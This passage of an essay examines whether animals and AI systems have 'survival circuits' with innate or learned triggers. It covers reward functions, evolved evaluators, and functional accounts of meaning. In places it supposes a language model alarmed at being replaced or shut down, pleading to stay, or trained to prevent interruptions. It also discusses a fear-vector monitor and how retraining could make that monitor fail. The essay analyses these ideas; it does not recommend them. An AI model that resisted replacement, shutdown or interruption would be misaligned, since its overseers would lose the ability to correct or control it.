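In the first encounter, the strike lowers only the estimate for the shadow, which came just before it. The call's estimate doesn't change, because the shadow's estimate was still zero when the agent updated the call's. In the second encounter, the call leads to the shadow, which the agent already rates badly, so the call's estimate falls too. Low estimates spread back to earlier events one step at a time. An agent that chooses actions leading to better-rated situations will eventually run for shelter when it hears the call, although the call has never hurt it.

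The agents in Singh and colleagues' experiments use a version of this rule called Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate for each action in each situation and assumes that the agent will take the best action next. Under either version, the call plays the same role as the tone that a rat learns to fear. A cue for food would become worth seeking in itself, like the tone that LeDoux's hungry rats pressed a bar to hear.

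So learning can attach new cues to a reward function, but the reward itself triggers no response. A foot shock teaches a rat and also makes it jump, but losing ten points only teaches the agent. The agent doesn't need to sense the strike, because the training procedure can subtract the points and adjust the weights without giving the network any input. Only the agent's learned estimates can set off behaviour.

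### Creatures that inherit their goals

An evaluator can also be inside the creature. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that had to find plants to eat and avoid carnivores. Each creature had two small neural networks. An action network chose its movements, and an evaluation network turned what it sensed into a single number rating its situation. Offspring inherited the starting weights of both networks, with mutations, but only the action network learned during life.

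The creature became more likely to repeat its last action when the evaluation rose from one moment to the next, and less likely when it fell. Suppose a creature inherits an evaluation of 0.2 for a nearby carnivore and 0.7 for sitting in a tree, where carnivores cannot find it. It will learn to climb trees when a carnivore appears. A creature that inherits the reverse values will learn to come down from trees and approach carnivores, and will probably leave few young. Natural selection therefore acts on the goals, and each creature learns how to reach the goals it inherits.

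The original report gave few of the settings needed to repeat the experiment and no statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world as a 100-by-100 grid and ran it 4,000 times for each kind of creature. Each run ended when the population died out or after 2,000 steps.

| Creatures | Average survival of the population, in steps |
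|---|---|
| Both evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning, without inheritance | 1,015 |
| Neither, with fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random wandering | 864 |
| Evolution, without learning | 837 |

Populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest, as Ackley and Littman had reported, but only about 6 per cent longer than populations with learning alone. Creatures that evolved without learning did worse than creatures that wandered at random. The advantage of combining evolution and learning may be larger than measured, because 479 of the populations with both were still alive when the runs stopped at 2,000 steps.

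The form of the creatures' brains mattered more. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced both networks with short lists of if-then rules whose conditions and strengths could still change gradually. Populations with these rules lasted 1,277 steps on average with evolution and learning, and 1,149 with learning alone. Both figures are higher than the one for neural creatures with evolution and learning.

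The evaluation network resembles an innate trigger much more closely than a reward function outside the agent does. It belongs to the creature and works throughout its life. It needs no learning to rate the first carnivore the creature meets. But its output is one number, and its weights are fixed, so it can't learn to respond to new cues. If a rustle in the grass regularly came before a carnivore, the action network might learn to move away from the rustle, but the evaluation network would never learn to rate the rustle as bad. Singh and colleagues point out that Ackley and Littman evolved the estimate of how good a situation is, which is normally learned.

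### What makes a good reward?

Singh and colleagues instead let the agents learn their value estimates and searched for the optimal reward function, which they define as the one that gives an agent the highest average fitness across a range of environments. Fitness is whatever counts as success over the agent's whole life. The agent has access only to its rewards, never to its fitness.

In one experiment, food was in one corner of a small grid and water in another, and their positions differed from one life to the next. Eating kept the agent from being hungry for one step, and each step without hunger added one to its fitness. Drinking itself added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 10 per cent at every step.

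The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Functions that rewarded only the absence of hunger did worse than many of the others. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalized thirst even though thirst did not directly reduce fitness. When this extra penalty was much larger than 0.04, the agents put so much effort into avoiding thirst that they ate too little.

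A second experiment put food inside closed boxes, and the agent could get it only by opening a box and eating at the next step. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps, so the agent could not gain fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box rewarding in itself. Agents with that function spent the first half of their lives opening boxes and were ready to eat when food arrived, while agents rewarded only for fitness still had to learn how to use the boxes.

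The experiments explain why a hard-wired reward might be based on something other than what ultimately matters, just as a mouse's defences respond to a protein rather than to rats themselves. They also suggest that the reward function holds what is true in every environment, such as that water helps, while the value estimates hold what is true only in the current one, such as where the water is. But Singh and colleagues chose very simple worlds in which they could check every reward function, and the agents' input included their thirst from the start. A reward function for dealing with people would need much richer information about the situation.

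### When the reward stays behind

Most language models no longer use a reward function once training ends, so nothing scores the released assistant's answers as it gives them. A user's praise reaches the assistant as text. If the user clicks a button to rate an answer, the company may use the rating to train a later model, but the rating doesn't change the model that gave the answer. Training often uses a second network to estimate value, which engineers normally discard as well.

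Textbook diagrams put the source of reward outside the agent, which Singh and colleagues consider seriously misleading for animals, since an animal's own brain generates its reward signals. They therefore divide the environment into an external part and an internal part, and count the internal part and the learner together as the organism. An engineer could likewise count the reward function as part of the system during training. But once the model is released, the reward function is no longer part of the system under either boundary.

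The objection is strong against treating rewards as innate triggers in today's assistants, but not against reward functions in general. A recommendation system that keeps adjusting to its users' clicks still receives its reward. A company can also use a reward network after release by having the model write several answers and showing the user the one that scores highest. The network then filters the answers, but the model never receives the score.

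### Evaluators that stay inside

Two proposals would keep a fixed evaluator in the running system. The first is Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which describes a general design for an agent, not a finished system. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the agent has a cost module that outputs a single number for its discomfort. One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or the violation of a built-in rule about behaviour. The other part, the critic, is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost. The agent chooses its actions to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run.

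LeCun's design combines a fixed evaluator, like that of Ackley and Littman's creatures, with learned estimates, like those of Singh's agents, so cues can acquire power through the critic. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes his reason for not letting learning change the intrinsic cost, which is to prevent "a kind of behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". If an agent could change what causes it discomfort, that would be the easiest way to avoid discomfort. LeCun also suggests that pain and hunger may correspond to the intrinsic cost, and fear and elation to the critic's predictions. In his earlier debate with Marcus, he denied that a machine needed any item on a list that included weighing costs against benefits, but this design hard-wires at least the costs.

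LeCun compares the intrinsic cost, which must never learn, to the amygdala. This is an odd choice because the lateral amygdala does learn. Its connections that carry a tone grow stronger when the tone is paired with a shock. The comparison suits the medial amygdala better. LeDoux describes a pathway in rodents that carries the smell of a predator from the nose through the medial amygdala to the hypothalamus, and on to a brainstem region that helps to organise defence. That pathway responds to predators without training. The amygdala as a whole therefore does the work of both the intrinsic cost and LeCun's trainable critic.

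A single number for discomfort is also too general to match a survival circuit's state. It can change everything the agent does, because all the agent's plans aim to lower it, but by itself it doesn't indicate whether the cause is a wound or an empty battery. LeDoux's circuits for defence and for feeding, by contrast, prepare the body in quite different ways.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes handles this better by dividing the brain in two. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* series last revised in January 2026, he describes more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume, including the cortex, the hippocampus and the amygdala, as a "learning subsystem" that starts out producing useless outputs and improves with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a "steering subsystem" full of specific instructions that the genome supplies.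 Byrnes compares these to the part of a company's tax software that attaches a particular form if the customer lives in Texas.

One of his examples is an undernourished animal. Its steering subsystem produces the sensation of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. This is a coordinated change of state on any definition. Learning can then attach new triggers to this state, because the cortex learns to predict the rewards. The steering subsystem can also act without the learning subsystem, which makes sense when an animal has to get something right from birth or when one mistake would kill it.

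Byrnes also explains why brains process the same sights twice, in the visual cortex for the learning subsystem and in an older structure, the superior colliculus, for the steering subsystem. For example, an animal might innately run from an expanding dark shape overhead. Its visual cortex may well learn to recognise that shape, but nobody can know in advance which cells will do this, so the genome cannot connect those cells to running away. The innate response needs a cruder detector whose position the genome controls. Fruit flies have a similar arrangement for smells, which go both to a region that learns and to one that does not.

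Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* adopts much the same picture, in which the steering subsystem consists of fixed rules "hand-coded" by evolution. This picture is still contested. Evolutionary psychologists who think the cortex contains inborn modules would reject the claim that it learns from scratch, and the smell pathway through the medial amygdala shows that the division doesn't follow the usual names of brain regions. "Fixed" is also too strong for some of the rules, since mice that spent a week in the dark froze at the shadow more often and ran from it less.

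Nobody has built the kind of machine that Byrnes's proposal describes. He has in mind a future system that learns as brains do, with an algorithm that he says people have yet to invent. Its programmers would decide what goes into its steering subsystem, and he expects them to include drives unlike any animal's, such as one to increase a company's bank balance. He also lists a drive to do what a human supervisor wants, but says no one knows how to implement it. Part of the difficulty is that the programmers would have to write a rule about what a person wants before the machine had any concept of wanting.

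### Why a concept is harder to wire than a smell

In July 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner used this problem to make a general argument about what evolution could have built into people. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) starts with an engineer who wants to build an AI that cares about trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree, but before training the engineer cannot know where in the network the concept will be or how the network will encode it. So the engineer cannot write code in advance that checks whether the AI is thinking about trees.

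Turner argues that the genome has the same problem with people. If the human cortex starts out more or less random, the genome cannot predict where a concept such as death will form, so it cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid. On his view, the same is true of thoughts about family, being cheated or having lower status than someone else. The genome can connect a circuit to the cells that bring in signals from the eye, because their positions are predictable. Detectors for cute faces, expanding shadows or a protein in rat urine would be possible.

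This fits the innate triggers that researchers have confirmed in animals rather well, since nearly all of them are simple sensory features. It also explains why it is difficult to hard-code a reaction to danger in a language model. A programmer can easily write a rule that responds to the words "shut down", but it would respond to a message about shutting down a factory and miss "we'll be moving to the new version on Friday". A rule that handled both messages correctly would have to refer to the idea of being replaced, which the model doesn't have before training.

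Turner considers whether concepts form in predictable places relative to one another, with edges in one area, shapes in the next and people further along, so that the genome could specify a circuit wired to the usual place for people. He replies that the brains of people who are blind from birth are organised very differently. Such a circuit would miss their concept of a person, yet they care about other people. This is good evidence against this mechanism but, as he admits, it leaves others open. He first put the chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events at under 4 per cent, raised it to 8 per cent after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, and lowered it to 3 per cent after reading about Lehrman's critique of Lorenz. The last change is hard to justify, because Lehrman showed that calling a behaviour innate leaves its development unexplained, which has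 little bearing on which kinds of detector a genome can build.

### Did evolution manage it anyway?

Several readers replied that evolution must have solved the problem, because people do care about things such as family and status. One of them, in the discussion under Turner's essay, calls the solution proxy matching, in which a simple inborn circuit detects something that usually accompanies the target, and a learned circuit gradually takes over from it. A newly hatched chick, for instance, follows any large thing that moves nearby. This is normally its parent, and the chick's brain soon learns to recognise that parent in detail. During the first days, however, the chick can attach itself to a human or even a glider, as one would expect if the inborn circuit were this crude.

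Turner replied that imprinting relies on direct sensory features throughout, so the genome never has to locate a learned concept. He is right, but the difference matters less for triggers than he suggests. The inborn detector determines what the learned one responds to, and the animal ends up with a response to its mother that no genome could have specified in advance. In LeDoux's account of the shock and the tone, too, the genome specifies a few simple stimuli and learning attaches the complicated ones to them.

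The most damaging reply to the essay is a later review. It notes that evolution built many control systems, including those for hunger and danger, long before there was a cortex. The cortex receives signals from these systems through the body's internal senses and learns partly by predicting them, so its concepts are connected to the old circuits from the beginning and don't have to be located later. In the review's example, merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the old bodily reactions. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives the genome meaningful access to abstract ideas. The example doesn't provide any, because a person could have learned the connection between weapons and fear in the ordinary way.

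Another reader proposed that the genome might bias the brain towards attending to shapes like snakes and spiders, rather than towards fearing them. People would then learn to fear snakes more often because they notice them more. This would be an elegant way for a simple feature to produce preparedness, but it can't explain why snakes helped Cook and Mineka's monkeys learn fear and didn't help them learn about food.

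The psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised a different objection in *The heritability of human values* (2022), which criticizes the wider theory that Turner was developing with Quintin Pope. In that theory, simple reward circuits and experience together produce human values. Miller cited twin and family studies, which find that differences in people's values are partly genetic. Turner replied that mathematical skill is heritable too, and nobody thinks evolution hard-coded mathematics. Genes could affect values without specifying any of them, by making one person's brain learn faster or respond more strongly to certain rewards. This is a fair reply, since heritability concerns why people differ and not how a trait develops.

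A commenter on Miller's essay guesses that the brain's inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code to describe, while everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. Even a few thousand lines would allow for many innate triggers, far more than the one or two rules in a typical robot.

Unlike evolution, engineers can also wait until a network has finished learning and then look for the concept. Researchers did this when they found an emotion vector for fear in Claude Sonnet 4.5. An engineer could write a rule that makes the assistant pause its task, save its work and ask a person for help when such a vector's activity passes some threshold. The rule would be hard-coded and the response coordinated, but because the trigger would be a learned concept, the rule could respond to threats in wording that no one had anticipated.

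The rule would also respond to ghost stories, because the same vector becomes active for fictional characters. A more serious problem is that further training may change how the network represents fear, and the fixed rule would then be monitoring a pattern that means something else. LeCun's design could have the same problem if the fixed cost module takes its input from a world model that keeps learning. Engineers would have to locate the concept again after every round of training, or stop training the part of the network that holds it.

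## Does a survival circuit need innate triggers at all?

No machine has yet been clearly shown to have an innate trigger of the kind a mouse has. There is a simple argument that every survival circuit needs at least one such trigger. If that is right, a trained system without one can't have a survival circuit.

### Where a chain of learned triggers ends

A mouse that fears a tone can learn to fear a light that regularly comes before the tone, even if the light never comes before a shock. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning, and LeDoux includes it in his table. The light gets its power from the tone, the tone gets its power from the shock, and the shock had its power from the start. The argument generalises from this case:

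1. Every survival circuit has at least one trigger.
2. Every trigger is either learned or innate.
3. A stimulus becomes a learned trigger only by association with something that is already a trigger.
4. A chain of such associations cannot go back for ever or run in a circle.

Therefore every survival circuit has at least one innate trigger.

The claim that every circuit has a trigger is hard to dispute. The brainstem region that directs defensive behaviour also detects signals from inside the body, so some triggers are internal, but they are still stimuli. A circuit that switched on at random would detect nothing and would not be a survival circuit.

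The division of triggers into learned and innate is less secure. Suppose someone tells a new employee that a certain siren means a gas leak, and the next day it sounds. The siren alarms her only because of an earlier experience, so it is not an innate trigger. But it was never paired with harm, so it does not fit LeDoux's definition of a learned trigger either. We can make the division complete by counting every trigger that depends on experience as learned, but then premise 3 has to hold for every kind of learning.

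It holds for Pavlovian conditioning, where the tone gains power because the shock already excites the cells that the tone signal reaches. It does not hold for gradient descent, which is the technical name for the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights in training. Imagine a network with a single weight, *w*, whose alarm has strength *w* when a warning is present and 0 otherwise. The weight starts at 0, so nothing alarms the network. The engineers want an alarm of 1 in response to the warning, and each training step removes half the remaining error:

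new *w* = *w* + 0.5 × (1 − *w*)

The alarm rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and after ten steps it exceeds 0.999. The engineers never paired the warning with something that already alarmed the network, because nothing did. Pretraining works the same way. If a clerk in a novel reads a letter of dismissal and begs to stay, training on that passage directly increases the probability of begging after such a letter.

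A defender of the argument could reply that the error plays the part of the shock, and that the network did not have to learn what counts as an error. That is true, but the error, like a reward, only drives learning and does not set off the alarm. The argument shows that learning needs some unlearned standard of success, such as a fixed reward function. It establishes an innate trigger only where the signal that drives learning also sets off the response, as a shock does.

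Gradient descent can't train some circuits if all their weights start at 0. If the signal passes through two weights in a row, the alarm is their product, and the change to each weight is proportional to the other, so if both start at 0, neither ever changes. Engineers avoid this by starting with small random weights. With both at 0.1, the alarm in response to the warning starts at 0.01, but any other signal with the same weights would set off an equally strong alarm. This faint sensitivity makes learning possible without favouring threats. Reinforcement learning also needs the response to occur now and then by chance, but a response that occurs at random has no trigger.

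The last premise is true, since every learner's history has a beginning, but it does not follow that there was a first trigger. Every mammal's mother is a mammal, and there have been only finitely many mammals, yet we don't conclude that some mammal had a non-mammal mother, because mammals evolved gradually from their ancestors. Triggers can emerge just as gradually in pretraining, as thousands of documents each make the network slightly more responsive to many threatening messages at once.

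The argument holds within a single conversation, where the weights no longer change. If a user links a blue ticket to being switched off, the ticket can alarm the assistant only because being switched off already does. The conversation did not teach the assistant to be alarmed by being switched off, but earlier training may well have. So the argument holds for a mouse in a conditioning experiment but not for a network during training.

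### Evolution as part of the definition

One could accept all this and still define a survival circuit as something that evolved, along with its triggers. A trained system would then have an imitation at most. LeDoux writes of "innate evaluative networks" and says that survival systems are wired to detect their own innate triggers. He introduced the term "survival circuit" partly so that neuroscientists could relate findings in rats to people, which they can do because the two species inherited much the same circuits. Findings about a rat's amygdala don't carry over to a language model in this way, which is a practical reason not to apply the term to machines.

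However, LeDoux also advises classifying circuits by their evolved function instead of by the responses they control, even far beyond mammals. Invertebrates lack an amygdala and the circuits that vertebrates share, but they have their own circuits for defence, feeding and reproduction. A fly's defence circuit therefore does not need the same wiring as a mouse's. The word "evolved" still excludes machines, but it does not make innate triggers necessary. A hypothetical bird could hatch with a working defence circuit that nothing can yet activate, watch which animals the adults avoid without being alarmed itself, and from then on flee from those animals. Its circuit would have evolved even though all its triggers were learned.

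*Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?* (2018), by the philosopher Andrea Scarantino, gives another reason to doubt that any one feature is essential. In his theory, "basic emotions" are programs that evolved to deal with recurring problems such as danger. He thinks learning can change both what activates such a program and what the animal then does, with rare exceptions such as the response to a suddenly looming object. He compares basic emotions to biological species, whose members tend to share a cluster of properties, although no single property is necessary.

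If survival circuits are a kind of this sort, a circuit could lack innate triggers and still belong. It might even lack an evolutionary history, though there is a tension in Scarantino's theory on this point, because he also insists that basic emotions must be evolutionary adaptations. That requirement is reasonable for a theory of animal emotions, but it does not show that nothing else could have a similar cluster of properties.

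### Functions that come from selection

LeDoux's advice relies on the idea of a function, and philosophers disagree about what gives something a function. On the etiological account, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed, a thing's function comes from its causal history. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) uses the example of a heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping, which helped earlier animals survive. The thumping is a side effect because it did not help them survive. The account also explains how things can malfunction, since a heart that has stopped still has the same history and therefore still has the function of pumping.

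Millikan and Neander disagree about what a circuit detects. Suppose a mouse flees from a black disc that grows on a screen. On Millikan's approach, the circuit detects whatever must be there for the response to succeed. Here that would be a hawk, and there is none, so the mouse has made a mistake. On Neander's approach, the circuit detects the feature it reacts to, so the mouse has correctly detected a growing dark shape. LeDoux's idea of a trigger is closer to Neander's view, since he counts a single chemical in a cat's odour as a trigger.

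The selection can happen within one lifetime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most defenders of such theories allow natural selection "or some other similar process". Garson and Papineau's *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* (2019) describes a rat in a new place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third that makes the rat eat. Eating red things feeds the rat, so its brain keeps the red neuron's connection and loses the blue neuron's. The surviving connection now has the function of making the rat eat when it encounters red things, although the rat's ancestors may never have met such objects.

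Justine Kingsbury objects that selection requires reproduction. If a person weighs two hypotheses and drops one, the other remains but has not reproduced. Garson and Papineau reply that limiting functions to things that reproduce is arbitrary, and that a trait has a function if it outlasts its rivals because of what it does.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think that training a network counts as selection in this sense. They call it a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a set of weights is its role in reducing error. They concede that mutations are random while gradient descent moves the weights towards lower error, but they think this is irrelevant, because both processes create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, find it less clear that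 training involves the relevant kind of selection, but add that on some leading theories learning is enough without selection.

The mathematics shows a real similarity. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) compares the rule for gradient descent with an equation that the biologist Russell Lande published in the 1970s:

- gradient descent: Δs = −η∇L
- Lande's equation: Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄

In the first equation, the weights s move a small distance, set by η, in the direction that reduces the error L. In the second, the average value z̄ of a trait in a population moves in the direction that raises average fitness W̄, at a rate that depends on the amount of heritable variation G. But the same work reports that Bayesian updating, which revises probabilities in light of evidence, also has this form. If the form were enough to create functions, revising a probability would create them too. Lande's equation also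 describes a population in which some individuals have more offspring than others, and training a single network involves no such population.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) argues that selection does not need a reproducing population. Its example is a lock with 23 wheels, each showing any letter of the alphabet. Guessing one whole combination per second would take about 10²⁵ years on average, but keeping each correct letter and spinning only the remaining wheels takes about ten minutes. The process finds a complicated solution by keeping what works, even though there is only one lock and it has no offspring. Arthur counts gradient descent as a similar process because weights change a lot when the error is large and barely change near a good solution, so good settings last longer.

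Arthur admits that the gradient biases the changes, but replies that selective breeding also controls variation. The comparison is weak because a breeder chooses among puppies that already differ, whereas gradient descent calculates an improvement and makes it without trying and rejecting alternatives. In Garson and Papineau's rat, by contrast, one connection survives because another loses. Reinforcement learning fits their account much better than pretraining does, because the model's answers vary at random and the high-scoring kinds become more common at the expense of the others. This is learning by trial and error, which Millikan accepted as a source of functions.

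Even if all training counts, it matters which function it confers. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a language model's immediate function, predicting the next piece of text, from further functions it may acquire by doing so. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes it as arguably difficult to find a function in pretraining that concerns the world outside the text. If the model's alarm at a message about its own replacement comes from pretraining, the alarm's function is probably to predict what frightened people write, not to protect the model. The alarm would then be working properly when the model pleads for a character in a novel, and malfunctioning when the model stays calm where the writer would have panicked.

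But if the alarm comes from reinforcement learning in which unfinished tasks received no reward, its function is to prevent interruptions, which is much closer to defence. On the etiological account, a trained system could have a survival circuit without innate triggers, but only if the right stage of training produced it.

### What the circuit does now

We could also define a survival circuit without reference to its history, as anything that currently detects a kind of danger or opportunity and coordinates a response to it. The origin of its triggers would still be useful evidence about when it responds. For example, if a model learned alarm from science fiction, we should expect the alarm in situations that resemble science fiction and test whether it occurs elsewhere.

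*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines arguments that use the training history of language models to cast doubt on their mental capacities. Some aim to show that this history makes a mental capacity unnecessary to explain a model's behaviour, and others that it rules one out. If only a model's present workings matter, the first kind of argument can still succeed, because training history can make one explanation more likely than another. But training history alone cannot rule out a mechanism that researchers have found operating in the network.

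Malfunction is the main difficulty for this view. When mice with a silenced vomeronasal organ walked up to a live rat, it was natural to say that their defences had failed. Garson and Papineau think that theories that leave out selection history have trouble explaining such failures, because a circuit that no longer does something no longer has that role. A defender can answer that the organ does the job in most mice, but this helps less with a language model, because every copy has the same weights and so the same defect. The engineers can still say that the circuit does not do what they want, which is enough for repairing it.

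### Two networks with the same weights

Suppose that one of the simulated agents from the hawk world, which learned to hide from growing dark patches, has a network of only a few hundred weights. A programmer who has never heard of this agent works out by hand the weights for an agent that hides from hawks and, by sheer coincidence, arrives at exactly the same numbers. The two agents will do the same thing in every situation, and they would still match after identical further training.

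Under the wording of LeDoux's table, a dark patch is an innate trigger for the hand-written agent but not for the trained one, because only the trained agent needed prior exposure to dark patches. The patch activates the same circuit in both agents, and examining the weights could not reveal which one has the innate trigger.

If survival circuits must have evolved, neither agent has one, regardless of how either works.

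The etiological account seems to separate them, since selection, broadly understood, shaped only the trained agent. But Coelho Mollo and Millière mention the view that artefacts get functions from their makers' choices, and the programmer wrote her network to avoid hawks. Millikan's theory also includes "derived" functions, which a new thing gets from whatever produced it. Roloff defends this category in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, similarly traces a language model's purposes back from gradient descent to the model's designers, and from them to evolution. So both circuits can have the function of avoiding strikes, one from training and the other from design.

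To remove design as well, suppose that an electrical fault scrambles an unrelated file into exactly these numbers. In a similar thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning in a swamp accidentally produces Swampman, a perfect physical double of a living person. Swampman has no selected functions, so on the etiological theory his thoughts are about nothing, which *Making AI Intelligible* calls "an arguably bad result". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe Nicholas Shea's response that Swampman's states would not have settled content at first, but could acquire it as he learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success and failure.

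The accidental network could acquire functions in the same way if it went on learning. With fixed weights, which most released language models have, it probably never would. Yet it would hide from its first hawk as quickly as the other two agents and survive for the same reason. The present-role view therefore seems best for deciding whether a system has a survival circuit. The etiological account addresses a different question, why the circuit exists. The trained agent has its circuit because the circuit prevented strikes, which is not true of the accidental one. A system's history is also still valuable evidence, because no one can work out what a large model will do by reading billions of weights.

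### From triggers to feelings

Whichever view is right, a trigger is poor evidence of feeling. LeDoux holds that survival circuits influence feelings only indirectly. Scientists who found circuits that control freezing in flies described them as functionally similar to the "fear" circuits of mammals, and he thinks this kind of wording invites journalists to conclude that flies have conscious feelings like ours. People could easily make the same mistake about a machine. Even an undisputed innate trigger would show that the machine reacts to something without having learned to, but not that the reaction feels like anything.

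Scarantino accepts the separation between behaviour and feeling but criticises LeDoux's terminology. LeDoux reserves "fear" for the feeling, partly because people misunderstand him otherwise. Scarantino replies that ordinary usage is mixed, since "Tom shot the bear because he was afraid" uses fear to explain an action. He also argues that scientists should not let common sense settle their definitions, just as astronomers did not keep calling Pluto a planet to avoid confusing the public. He uses "basic fear" for the state that motivates defence, whether or not the animal feels it. If we set aside his requirement that such states evolved, Scarantino could say that a machine has fear and LeDoux could say that it has none, even if they agreed about everything inside it.

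Both are sympathetic to higher-order theories of consciousness, on which a state becomes conscious only when the mind also represents that state. On such a theory, researchers would have to ask whether the machine represents its own alarm, and it would not matter whether the trigger was innate or learned. Panksepp took defensive behaviour in animals as strong evidence of feeling, but he was writing about circuits that mammals share, and a language model has none of them.

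A machine's lack of innate triggers doesn't show that it feels nothing. On LeDoux's account, a person can fear that a certain politician will win an election while no survival circuit is active.
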